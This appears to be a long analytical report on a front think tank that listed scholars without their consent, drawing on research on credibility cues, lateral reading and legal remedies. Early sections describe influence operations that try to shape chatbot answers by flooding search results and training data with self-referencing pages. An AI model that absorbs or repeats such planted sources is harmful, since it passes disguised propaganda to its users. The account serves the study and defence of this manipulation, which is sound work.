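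A website can affect a chatbot's answers if its pages are in the model's training data or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that SDA's approach was to flood search engines with pages that refer to one another, and that it would reach chatbots indirectly this way. She was more worried about smaller languages, where developers may have too few specialists to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

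Baker and Bengani found an apparent example in Armenia. A media group that works with SDA runs websites that credited pictures to a Wikipedia-style site, even though the pictures were available on Wikipedia, Shutterstock or social media. The aim may have been to make an unknown site look like an established source. The site's internet provider suspended it and two similar sites on 9 June, two days after the Armenian election. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last, because they lack the editors to stay up to date.

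Developers can also filter such material out of their training data, as Meta does with content from known influence operations. But filtering cannot catch an operation that nobody has identified yet, such as IBI before August 2026.

### The Hanover Institute

Israel has also been accused of writing for chatbots. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that published more than 100 articles in less than a month. The American advertising firm Piro runs it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. An April 2026 invoice came to $900,000, and a second came to $100,000 for two months of work. The first also covered scripts and social media material, so the website alone may have cost much less.

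Every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Does Amnesty International Describe Israel’s Actions as Genocide and Apartheid?* (2026) opens with "Yes", then discusses the documents behind the claim. 404 Media ran three articles through the detection tool Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. The site also has an llms.txt file, a plain-text page that makes a website easier for language models to read. Piro advertises a service for shaping what chatbots say about its clients.

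Unlike IBI, which hid its sponsor, Hanover has a sponsor on the public record, so it is not a front organisation in the strict sense. Piro has registered as a foreign agent in the United States, files copies of the articles with the Justice Department and puts a disclosure at the foot of every page. Hanover also names no authors, arguing that a finding should be judged by its sources, whereas IBI displayed hundreds of names.

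Chatbots could make the first difference matter less, because they may repeat a Hanover article's argument without the disclosure that readers of the article can scroll down to. 404 Media shows that Piro tried to influence chatbots, but gives no example of an answer that changed as a result.

### Whether a chatbot has cited IBI

OpenAI, Meta and Brandt report no case of a chatbot citing IBI. None of them mentions testing for it, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it never happened.

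The index would be the most likely thing for a chatbot to pick up. Few other websites rank countries by sovereignty, so a chatbot asked which country is the most sovereign might well find this site.

Anyone could test this by asking several chatbots the same questions in several languages, with web search on and off, and recording the sources they give. Each question should be repeated because answers vary. The results would be weak evidence of how chatbots answered in the months before August 2026, because a chatbot that searches for IBI now may find the reports that exposed it. An answer that cites the index as part of a Russian operation also doesn't help the people who built the index.

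## How a borrowed name makes readers believe

Suppose a reader reads that the United Kingdom scores about 77 out of 100 for political sovereignty. She cannot check the score, because IBI does not publish the answers its experts supposedly gave, and scoring the country herself would take weeks. So she asks the easier question of whether she can trust the people who produced the number.

A reader has probably never heard of the International Burke Institute, so she judges it by the people it lists as affiliates. She may well have heard of Francis Fukuyama, and she thinks that if he and hundreds of other scholars work with the institute, it must be serious.

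She may not notice that this conclusion assumes the scholars looked into the institute before they joined. A professor with a good name would want to know who runs the place and who pays for it, and if hundreds of them checked and stayed, she hardly needs to check herself. But at least five of the people on IBI's list had no chance to check, because nobody had asked them, and two were dead. When she trusts IBI because of them, she is relying on the reputations of people who never gave it their support.

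Relying on other people's checks is usually sensible. Few patients inspect a hospital before an operation, because they assume good surgeons would refuse to work in a bad one. The shortcut fails when somebody can display the names of experts who never made the check.

### Why a signal has to be costly

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out when such a shortcut is reliable, using job applicants as his example. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, so the employer looks at their education. Spence calls education a signal because applicants can choose how much of it to get, whereas they cannot change their age. His critical assumption is that the signal must be easier for productive applicants to get than for unproductive ones. Otherwise both kinds will acquire it equally and the employer will learn nothing from it.

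In his numerical example, half-hearted workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group only y/2, in effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't bother if it costs them more than that, so y\* must be above 1. The good workers will bother if y\*/2 is less than 1, so y\* must be below 2. Any threshold that satisfies

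1 < y\* < 2

separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

Now suppose that forged diplomas reduce the cost for the less productive group to y/2 as well. Everyone will then reach any threshold below 2, and the employer will pay everyone 2. If the two groups are the same size, the applicants' average output is only 1.5. The employer soon notices this and stops paying extra for diplomas.

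A reader of an expert list wants to know whether the scholars agreed to be on it, but she sees only their names and portraits. Getting that agreement is hard and may take an institute years of decent research. It is harder for a dubious institute, because the scholars it approaches can look it up and refuse. But anyone can copy names and portraits from university websites in an afternoon.

A fake institute may also have less to lose by lying. A respected institute that invented an affiliation could lose donors, staff and a reputation built over decades, while an operation that made up its institute last year can drop the name and start again under a new one.

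Spence's employer sees what each new worker produces and corrects any mistaken belief about diplomas. But someone reading a think tank's website usually never learns whether the institute was genuine, so she can go on trusting expert lists long after fake institutes have started copying them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader gives an unfamiliar site a 50 per cent chance of being a genuine institute. She thinks 60 per cent of genuine institutes show a list of well-known scholars, but only 5 per cent of fakes do. Then she sees such a list on the site.

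Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

P(genuine | list) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.92

In a hypothetical set of 200 institute websites, half are fake. If 60 of the genuine sites and five of the fakes show a list of experts, 92 per cent of the sites with lists are genuine. But if fakes can copy a list as easily as genuine institutes can compile one, 60 fakes will show one too. Then only 60 of the 120 sites with lists are genuine, which is 50 per cent, the same share as among all 200 sites.

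| Share of fakes that show a list | Chance that a site with a list is genuine | Chance that a site without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

The reader makes a mistake when she relies on the top row after conditions have changed to those in the bottom row. She is 92 per cent confident in a site when she should be 50 per cent confident, and a fake gains those 42 points by copying names. The copying also hurts honest institutes, because a careful reader who knows about it will discount their lists too.

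A long list of names can also mislead the reader. A list of 200 scholars represents 200 separate judgements only if each scholar decided to join. If one person copied the names, the list represents none of the scholars' judgements, however long it is. One false name should therefore make the reader much less confident in the others, since it is a sign of how the list was compiled.

### The same article from Oppenheimer and from Pravda

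Experiments show that the name on a text affects real readers, even though they do not calculate like this. The classic experiment is by Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable nuclear submarine. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either could carry the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

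The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what they thought was an unrelated survey. They answered again right after reading and again four weeks later. The 61 students who attended all three sessions produced 244 readings, half of them with a trusted source.

Students in Hovland and Weiss's study learned about as much from distrusted sources such as Pravda as from trusted ones such as Oppenheimer, but were less willing to accept the distrusted sources' conclusions. They answered 84 per cent of the factual questions correctly for one group of sources and 82 per cent for the other. The share of readings after which students moved towards the article's position, minus the share after which they moved away from it, was 23.0 per cent for trusted sources and 6.6 per cent for distrusted ones.

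The effect varied a lot between topics. On submarines, the net change was 36 per cent for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted produced a slightly larger change than *Fortune* magazine.

Hovland and Weiss mention that some of their sources were fictitious but plausible, which is particularly relevant to IBI. They don't identify these sources, but the famous journal is the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine" was very probably one of them. Almost 95 per cent of the students who rated it called it trustworthy, slightly more than for Oppenheimer. If the journal was invented, a plausible name was enough for most of these students to trust it.

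The experiment has limits as a guide to websites. The students had to read the articles, but a person online can leave. No group read an article without a source, so the gap between 23.0 and 6.6 per cent could mean that a good name makes an article more persuasive, that a bad one makes it less so, or both.

Later research suggests that most of the gap exists because a bad name makes a message less persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled decades of similar experiments and found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no information about the source. People apparently assumed that an unnamed source was credible. IBI's list may therefore have prevented suspicion more than it added belief. Readers may wonder who is behind an unknown institute with no visible staff, and a page of professors seems to tell them.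 But internet users may be warier than laboratory volunteers, in which case a good name would make more difference online.

### What is left after a month

Hovland and Weiss found that a trusted name no longer had an advantage after four weeks. Agreement with trusted sources fell by 10.7 percentage points to about 12 per cent, while agreement with distrusted ones rose by 7.4 points to about 14 per cent. By then, in more than a third of cases, the students could no longer name the source. Hovland and Weiss thought that people remember an argument but stop connecting it with the person who made it, so their reason for rejecting it fades.

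Psychologists call the delayed rise in a distrusted source's persuasiveness the sleeper effect, and they have long argued about it. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) repeated a sleeper-effect experiment seven times with 656 people in all and found no rise. They found that credible sources became less persuasive over time, at least among people who were not prepared to argue back.

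Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis covers 72 data sets from 24 reports. It expresses each change as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

| What people received | Average change in agreement over time (d) |
|---|---|
| Message with a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message with any reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
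| Message with a distrusted source as the reason for doubt | +0.02 |
| No message at all | +0.08 |

Among people who had a reason to doubt a message, agreement with it grew no more over time than among people who had never seen the message. The evidence is stronger that messages from credible sources become less persuasive over time, so a reader persuaded by Fukuyama's name would probably be less convinced a month later.

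However, agreement rose by about 0.25 when the warning came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about what they had read. Anyone who read IBI's reports before it was exposed in August 2026 also got the warning afterwards. Some of its most attentive readers might therefore drift back towards its conclusions, even though they had heard that the institute was a front. This is speculative, because the warning in the experiments came directly after the text, while IBI's readers may have waited months for theirs.

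According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Albarracín and her colleagues later found that weak arguments from a credible source can also become more persuasive over time if people focus on the source and forget how weak the arguments were. This effect may be the closer match to IBI, which put distinguished names on the same website as crude country reports.

### Titles, local names and other cheap cues

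More recent experiments test cues that anyone can type. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people X posts containing medical claims. They varied the title in the sender's display name ("Dr.", "MD" or none), the sender's gender, the profile description and whether the post linked to a scientific source.

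Either title made the posts more credible, and it made no difference which one. Li and colleagues call the effect small, although their figures imply that the title accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers. They also estimated that readers moved about 18 per cent of the way from their own opinion towards the sender's if the sender had "Dr." in the name, and 0.3 per cent if there was no title.

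The profile description and the link made no significant difference. The link was the only cue that would have helped readers check the claim, whereas anyone can add "Dr." to a name. The experiment was exploratory, most participants were in their twenties, and 180 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the links. Still, the result fits the idea that readers respond to a credential without asking where it came from.

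Li and colleagues then put these estimates into a simulated social network. When they added malicious users, preventing them from posing as experts mattered more than reducing their number. This result comes from a model with many simplifications, such as experts who all agree.

An outlet's name can make readers trust it, much as a person's title can. In survey experiments for *Can Americans' trust in local news be trusted?*, Peterson, Darr and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an unfamiliar news outlet more if its name sounded local. When people judged websites covering their own area, they trusted unreliable sites that seemed local more than reliable ones that did not. In an earlier experiment for *Assessing the Credibility of Deceptive Local Media*, Darr (2023) showed people the same headline attributed to different sources. They rated a fake local website as credible as a real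 local television station, but rated a fake newspaper lower. IBI's Tel Aviv address may have similarly helped it by making it look like an outside observer of European politics, but nobody has tested this.

Warnings help only a little. Harvey's *Pink slime alert* describes a study, led by the Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca, of websites that imitate local newspapers but publish largely automated and often partisan stories. Forty-six per cent of participants preferred such a site to a real news site. Among those first given a tip sheet on spotting credible sources, 41 per cent still did, even though they had used the tips.

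One of the tips was to check the bylines. On IBI's website, this could have misled readers further, because some bylines, such as Susan Ariel Aaronson's, were correct.

Publicity about fakes also makes a known name more valuable. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports a field experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which showed some readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell slightly, including in the newspaper itself. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 per cent, and after five months the paper had kept 1.1 per cent more of these subscribers. People who feel less able to judge for themselves apparently turn to a source they know. This helps an honest newspaper, but it also means an impostor can gain more from using a well-known name.

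### How historians and fact-checkers judged a front organisation

All these experiments tested ordinary readers or students. Scholars might be better at recognizing a false institute, since they examine sources for a living. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) tested this by recording what 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University did on screen as they judged live websites and thought aloud.

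One site, minimumwage.com, argued against raising the minimum wage. It called itself a project of the Employment Policies Institute, supposedly a nonpartisan research organisation. Both were the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels. Of these studies, this is the closest to the IBI case, since visitors had to recognise that a research institute was a front organisation.

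| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who traced the site to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers did better because they read less of the site. One of them looked at the article for six seconds, opened the "About" page to find the institute's name, and searched for that name in a new browser tab. She soon found a *New York Times* reporter's account of visiting the institute's address and seeing no sign that it had an office there. She reached her verdict in little more than two minutes, before going back to the article. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means judging a website by leaving it and checking independent sources about it. Most of the historians and students read vertically, down the page.

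In another task, participants compared the websites of two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker recognised the Academy as more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose between them, and 60 per cent of the students preferred the College.

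In giving their reasons, seven of the ten historians commented on the list of references under the splinter group's article, and one decided the site could be trusted because its footnotes cited "perfectly credible sources." But anyone can cite a good journal without its endorsement, and these journals had not endorsed the group, just as Aaronson had not endorsed IBI.

These historians were applying a rule that works in their own profession, where editors, reviewers and rivals punish false citations. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg's point that these safeguards do not apply to unfamiliar websites. In Spence's terms, a footnote is a costly signal in a scholarly journal but not on a website. Wineburg and McGrew also attribute the errors to what psychologists call the representativeness heuristic, according to Digital Promise, an education nonprofit.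 People judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member, and IBI closely resembled a think tank.

The study was small, and Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that his sample was "the opposite of a random sample" because he had chosen people he expected to do well. That makes the historians' results more striking, but it also means the percentages cannot be generalized to all historians. People can at least learn the method. *Lateral reading* (2021), a later study of an online college course, cites several earlier experiments in which school and college students became better at evaluating websites after in-person lessons.

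Lateral reading would have worked less well on IBI before August 2026. The fact-checkers succeeded partly because reporters had already investigated Berman. Before then, nobody had publicly exposed IBI, so a search for its name would have turned up its own pages and perhaps the articles by Rachel Avraham. One of the historians had the same problem when she searched for minimumwage.com and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

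Readers would have learned more by searching for the experts than for the institute. Within a few minutes, they could have found that Kate Howell was a food scientist or that Shlomo Avineri had died in 2023. Operators can fill the search results for an institute they invented with their own material, but they cannot easily do that for a professor with a thirty-year career.

### Whether it matters without an audience

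No study has measured whether IBI's expert list changed anyone's mind. The experiments show that names and titles can influence people who see them, but few people saw the ones on IBI's list. Only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages.

Fake local news sites have also tried to build influence this way, but they have attracted few readers. In Medill Local News Initiative's *As 'pink slime' aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023), Tim Franklin of Northwestern University said a Stanford study had shown there was not much of an audience for such sites, even though their number had grown rapidly.

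OpenAI nevertheless considers IBI's infrastructure more significant than its audience. Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that the infrastructure was notable despite the operation's unremarkable reach. Both have some reason to favor this view. OpenAI announced the discovery of an operation with hardly any readers, so it needs another reason why the operation matters, and Brandt uses the case to argue that AI developers should publish such reports regularly. They may still be right, but "infrastructure" covers two different arguments, one better than the other.

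The weaker argument is that IBI could have grown. False listings become riskier as an audience grows, because the people listed are more likely to hear about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people are listed for ten months and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every month of finding out and complaining in public. The chance that nobody does so is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 per cent. If a larger audience raised each person's monthly chance to 1 in 100, the chance that nobody complained would be practically zero. IBI's list may have lasted as long as it did because so few people looked at it. The operators could have replaced the false names with willing experts before expanding, but then they would have had to do the recruiting they had avoided by copying names.

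The better argument is that an institute needs only a few readers if they are the right ones. An editor deciding whether to run an article might glance at the expert list and be reassured. The newspaper's readers would then trust the newspaper without ever seeing the list. The list might also reassure a scholar invited to contribute or a speaker invited to a conference, so false listings could help recruit real participants. Follower counts would miss all of these effects, as well as the effect of a chatbot that repeated the index to its users.

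So far there is little evidence for this. IBI did get its index into outside publications, but at least two of the known articles came from a writer who had called herself one of its experts, and nobody has reported that an editor looked at the list before accepting an article. The list may instead have been meant to impress a sponsor. Operators who depend on a sponsor's money have good reason to show off an institute with Chomsky and Fukuyama on its website, whether or not Western readers visit it.

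*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) surveyed about 800 people in Spain and 800 in the United Kingdom, who read short texts based on false stories and rated their credibility from 1 to 7. The texts appeared in a neutral layout that resembled no media outlet, so that people would judge only the writing. A similar experiment could help show whether a borrowed reputation makes readers believe a text. Every participant would read the same text, but the presenting institute's list of experts would vary. One group would see no experts, another well-known scholars, and a third invented names with academic titles.

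If well-known scholars raised the ratings and invented ones did not, fame would be doing the work, and IBI would have had good reason to take real names. If both lists did equally well, it could have saved itself the trouble. The researchers would need the scholars' permission, of course, and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group would need

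n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people

which is far more than the 27 or so in a typical group in the sleeper-effect experiments. A second round of questions a month later would show whether any advantage lasted. The participants should include editors and researchers, since the better argument for infrastructure is about them.

Such an experiment would not show what happened with IBI. To find out, somebody would have to go through the reputable outlets and academic texts in which Šlerka found the institute's material and separate the writers with ties to IBI from those without. They would then have to ask the writers without ties how they found the material and what persuaded them to use it. If there are many of these writers, and they remember the expert list, OpenAI and Brandt are right about the infrastructure. If nearly every citation leads back to someone working with the institute,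 the list probably fooled very few people.

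## What the people named and their institutions can do

Scholars who find their names on a list like IBI's can deny the connection, ask the site to remove them, complain to the companies that keep the site online or make it easy to find, and in some cases sue. The best choice depends on what the site took. IBI listed Susan Ariel Aaronson with a paper she had written. It credited the Nottingham professor with a paper by Yunas Samad and omitted Samad's name.

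### A public denial

Anyone falsely listed can publish a denial without the operator's help. The most useful place for it is probably the scholar's own university page, where an editor who searches for the name will find it. The denial should give the date, name the site and state which of its texts, if any, the scholar wrote.

A public denial removes nothing from the site, and it may reach more people than the listing did, since IBI had so few followers. The Nottingham professor, whom OpenAI did not name, could instead send a dated email to the head of department and Samad's journal. That would help the professor answer a later accusation of plagiarism without publicising the byline.

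Scholars should save the page in a public archive before they complain. IBI soon changed the byline on Kate Howell's page, and without OpenAI's screenshot she might have struggled to prove what IBI had published.

### A request to the site

Anyone listed can ask the operator to remove their name, photograph and biography. A request has no legal force of its own, but an operator who ignores it cannot easily claim later that the listing was an honest mistake. CGS Monitor ignored such demands in 2017, and the two Brookings scholars wrote that they were exploring other responses but did not name any.

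IBI is easier to reach. It has a named director, and VSquare identified Igor Kaminnyk as the founder of the Israeli nonprofit, which is registered under a slightly different name, "The Burke International Institute". The registration doesn't show who compiled the expert list, but it gives a lawyer an organisation to write to.

Samad could also cite IBI's claim of "full source attribution", which The Jerusalem Post quoted, in a complaint to IBI. IBI may only correct the byline, as it did with the migration brief. No published account describes IBI removing anyone at their own request.

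### Copyright notices

Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a hosting company avoids liability for a customer's infringement if it promptly removes the material after a proper notice, as does a search engine that removes the link. Only the copyright owner or the owner's agent can send a notice, and the sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they have this authority. Howell therefore could not send one for the migration brief, although the Migration Policy Institute presumably could.

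The copyright in a portrait like Howell's usually belongs to the photographer or an employer, and either could send a takedown notice for the picture. The notice would not cover her name, because copyright does not protect names.

Samad has the strongest position, provided he kept the copyright, as open-access authors often do. Under section 6 of the current Creative Commons Attribution licence, a reuser who breaks the conditions loses permission automatically but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. IBI could perhaps keep the article online lawfully by crediting him.

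Aaronson's position is weaker because the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which published her article, may own the copyright. If the Centre used a Creative Commons licence, IBI may also have had permission to repost the text. Such a licence would not have covered the rest of her page, because section 2 gives no permission to imply that an author is connected with the reuser.

An anonymous operator can contest a notice, but only by giving a name, address and telephone number and accepting the jurisdiction of an American court. People hiding in Russia are unlikely to want to do that, though their representatives in Israel might. The copyright owner can also ask a US court for a subpoena requiring the host to identify its customer. These measures work best against American companies. A host elsewhere may ignore the notice, and even if a search engine removes the link, the page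 stays up.

### False endorsement and the use of a name

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, covers false statements about a person's "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else's goods or services, a description that fits false listing quite well. Being a nonprofit would not necessarily protect IBI, because a federal appeals court held in *United We Stand America* (1997) that a political organisation's activities can count as services.

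Courts usually want the claimant's name to have some commercial value. Francis Fukuyama could show this easily and Aaronson perhaps could, but most people on the list would struggle. The Nottingham professor can point to *King v. Innovation Books* (1992), in which the novelist Stephen King stopped a studio from presenting a film as his when he had no part in making it. Samad cannot use the section to recover his credit, because the Supreme Court held in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced them, not whoever came up with the ideas in them.

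Another obstacle is that section 43(a) covers only uses of a name in American commerce, as the Supreme Court decided in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). IBI would argue that somebody in Israel or Russia put the names online.

State laws on the right of publicity protect people's control over how their name and picture are used. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code provides at least $750 in damages, but mainly for use in products or advertising. Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law similarly cover advertising and trade. An expert page on a free website does not fit neatly under these statutes. Aaronson works in Washington, DC, where courts recognise a broader claim against someone who takes another person's name for their own benefit. That claim fits her case better, but she would still have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over IBI.

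Suing in Israel would avoid that problem. Section 2(6) of Israel's Protection of Privacy Law forbids using a person's name or picture for profit, and section 29A allows a court to award up to 50,000 shekels without proof of damage. IBI would surely argue that it did not use the names for profit because it is a nonprofit.

Two of the scholars credited with papers they didn't write could also sue in their own countries. Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to be falsely named as the author of a work, which is almost exactly the Nottingham professor's complaint. The politician Alan Clark won a case under it in 1998 over a newspaper's spoof of his diaries. Australia's Copyright Act gives Howell a similar right. Both scholars would still have to serve the claim on an organisation abroad and enforce any judgment there.

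### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and unlawfully used data erased (Article 17). An organisation normally has a month to respond. Article 14 also requires organisations that collect personal data from other sources to inform the people concerned, usually within a month. If the regulation applies to IBI, the institute should have informed Radim Polčák that it was using his data long before Šlerka wrote to him.

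It is unclear whether the GDPR applies to IBI. Under Article 3, an organisation with no office in the EU is covered only if it uses people's data in connection with offering them goods or services, free or paid, or with monitoring their behaviour. IBI's advertising mainly targeted France, which is some evidence that it offered its website to Europeans. But it used Polčák's data to present him as an expert, not to offer him anything, and a court might find the connection too weak. IBI could also invoke the exceptions for free expression and academic work, although they are a poor defence for inventing an affiliation.

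A complaint to a search engine looks more promising, because the large ones have offices in the EU. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must remove a page from the results for a person's name if that person shows that the information on it is manifestly inaccurate. Polčák could show this with a letter from his university. The page would remain online, and people outside Europe could still find it.

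The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation, which the Nottingham professor could use. It offers little to Samad, who complains that his name is missing. The EU regulation does not protect the dead, so Shlomo Avineri's family cannot rely on it.

### The domain registrar

A registrar is the company through which somebody registers a web address. Section 3.18 of its agreement with ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, requires it to investigate reports of abuse. Since 2024 registrars have also had to act on well-evidenced cases of malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting visitors to a fraudulent site) and spam that delivers any of these. That duty doesn't cover false biographies, but a registrar may choose to suspend a site under its own terms.

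Anyone can also complain that the domain's registration details are false. Section 3.7.7 lets a registrar suspend a domain if its owner deliberately gave false details, but this is hard to prove because registrars usually hide the details from the public. ICANN's procedure for disputed domain names doesn't help, because it only covers addresses that resemble the complainant's trademark, and "ibi.institute" doesn't resemble the name of any of the experts or their institutions.

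Governments have more power. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it attributed to Doppelgänger, arguing in part that the cloned news sites infringed trademarks. IBI did not clone any newspapers, so prosecutors would need another basis for a seizure, such as payments from a sanctioned company.

| Remedy | Aaronson, listed with her own paper | Nottingham professor, credited with Samad's paper | Samad, the true author |
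|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Only if she or her publisher owns the rights and no licence allowed reposting | No, except perhaps for a copied photograph | Yes, if he owns the rights |
| US false-endorsement claim | Possible | Possible, but hard from abroad | No |
| Claim over the use of a name | Possible in Washington, DC, or Israel | Yes, for false attribution under UK law | No |
| Data protection request | Little practical use from the United States | Yes, under UK rules, if they reach IBI | No |
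| Complaint to the registrar | Unlikely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed |

No one on the list is known to have sued. A court case could easily cost more than a small nonprofit can pay, so most scholars would do better to publish a denial and complain to search engines.

### What universities and publishers can check

A university cannot easily search the web for thousands of employees every month, but it can search for its own name alongside words such as "expert" or "fellow". Searches also need to cover organisations that a fake site wrongly names as employers. IBI presented Howell as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute, so her real employer, the University of Melbourne, could have missed her page by searching for its own name, while the Migration Policy Institute could have found it.

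Samad's publisher could have searched for a distinctive sentence from the article, which would find a copy under any byline, while searching for names would never have helped him.

Institutions also have a stronger legal position than their staff, because their names are often trademarks. The Insider obtained denials from five supposed partners, and any of them could complain to a host about the use of its name without waiting for the scholars. A university could also list known false affiliations on one page, so that each professor wouldn't have to write a separate denial.

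The invented authors described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) pose a slightly different problem for preprint servers. An institutional email address shows only that the author controls an account at that domain, and an operator who owns an institute's domain can create as many accounts as he likes. A server should therefore also check the institution, for instance by looking for earlier publications and for colleagues at established universities, and by contacting a co-author through an independently found address. These checks would slow down honest newcomers, so they make most sense for papers that promote a new institute's product.

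Opinion editors could ask every contributor whether any organisation mentioned in the article has paid them, listed them or given them a title. Rachel Avraham's article about Greece and the United Kingdom appeared without a disclosure. Under this practice, she would have had to answer that question before it was published.

Editors can also write to a few people on an institute's list, a quick form of lateral reading. Suppose half the people on a list never agreed to appear, and half of those who get an email answer it. Each email to a person picked at random then has a 25 per cent chance of producing a denial. The chance of at least one denial from n emails is

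1 − 0.75ⁿ

which is 58 per cent for three emails and 76 per cent for five. The numbers are invented, but the check costs an editor perhaps ten minutes. It would have worked even before IBI's exposure.

### Regular reports from AI companies

In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies already do. Her main reason is that AI companies can see activity that governments and social media platforms may miss. Regular reports would also create a public record, give journalists and researchers leads, and let companies act on each other's findings. The proposal is Brandt's alone, since the Council takes no positions on policy.

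In the IBI case, Meta found its part of the network by following up information from OpenAI, and journalists then found more of the people involved. An earlier OpenAI report, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had first exposed a year before. The operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, so a single company's report may cover only part of an operation.

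One weakness of these reports is that they are voluntary. A company decides what to investigate, what to publish and when, and it has a commercial reason to prefer cases in which it caught the culprits early. It can also change its schedule. Meta published quarterly reports until May 2025, then nothing in the series until December, when it covered two quarters. It now publishes twice a year. IBI registered as a nonprofit and began publishing during that seven-month gap, although there is no evidence that an earlier report would have caught it.

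The reports are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not publish any of the prompts it used to link the accounts to Russia or say how many accounts it had banned. Meta discloses such numbers and publishes technical indicators, such as web addresses, that other investigators can look for. OpenAI could at least have listed the 36 articles in its sample. Releasing more account data would expose users' private conversations and show operators how to avoid detection, so giving an independent auditor confidential access might be better than publishing everything.

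A legal duty to report would deal with the first objection, but to find more operations, companies might monitor more of their users' conversations, most of which have nothing to do with propaganda.

Companies should tell the people whose names an operation has used. Polčák learned of his page from journalists, although OpenAI had looked at the expert list in July. A short email to each person would have given them time to save the evidence and prepare a denial.

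### Whether AI rules would have helped

Aaronson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that little federal regulation exists for cases like her own and that the problem needs handling from the top. She said the Trump administration was doing nothing effective and was "governing AI in an opaque manner", which does not build trust. She studies the subject as a leader of TRAILS, a federally funded institute for trustworthy AI.

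Her complaint about federal law is stronger than her complaint about AI. IBI could list her and copy her article without a language model, and OpenAI says its models did not write the site's articles. A rule about what AI systems may generate would not have covered her page unless someone used another company's model to build it.

The EU's AI Act offers only limited help. Article 50 requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This might have covered some of the ChatGPT posts about IBI, but operators who hid their nationality would probably not have labelled them. The article also covers deepfakes, but the Act defines these as resembling existing people, places or events, so the definition may not cover a video of an invented analyst and certainly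 does not cover copied scholarship.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill that US senators reintroduced in 2025, has a similar gap. It would cover realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance, but not Aaronson's typed name or a real photograph of Howell.

A rule against impersonation by any technology would fit better. The Federal Trade Commission has had one since April 2024. It forbids false claims of affiliation with businesses, including nonprofits, so it could cover IBI's claims about its partners. But only the commission can enforce the rule, and it has limited power over genuine nonprofits, so it might first have to show that IBI was not one. In 2024 the commission also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, a protection Aaronson lacked.
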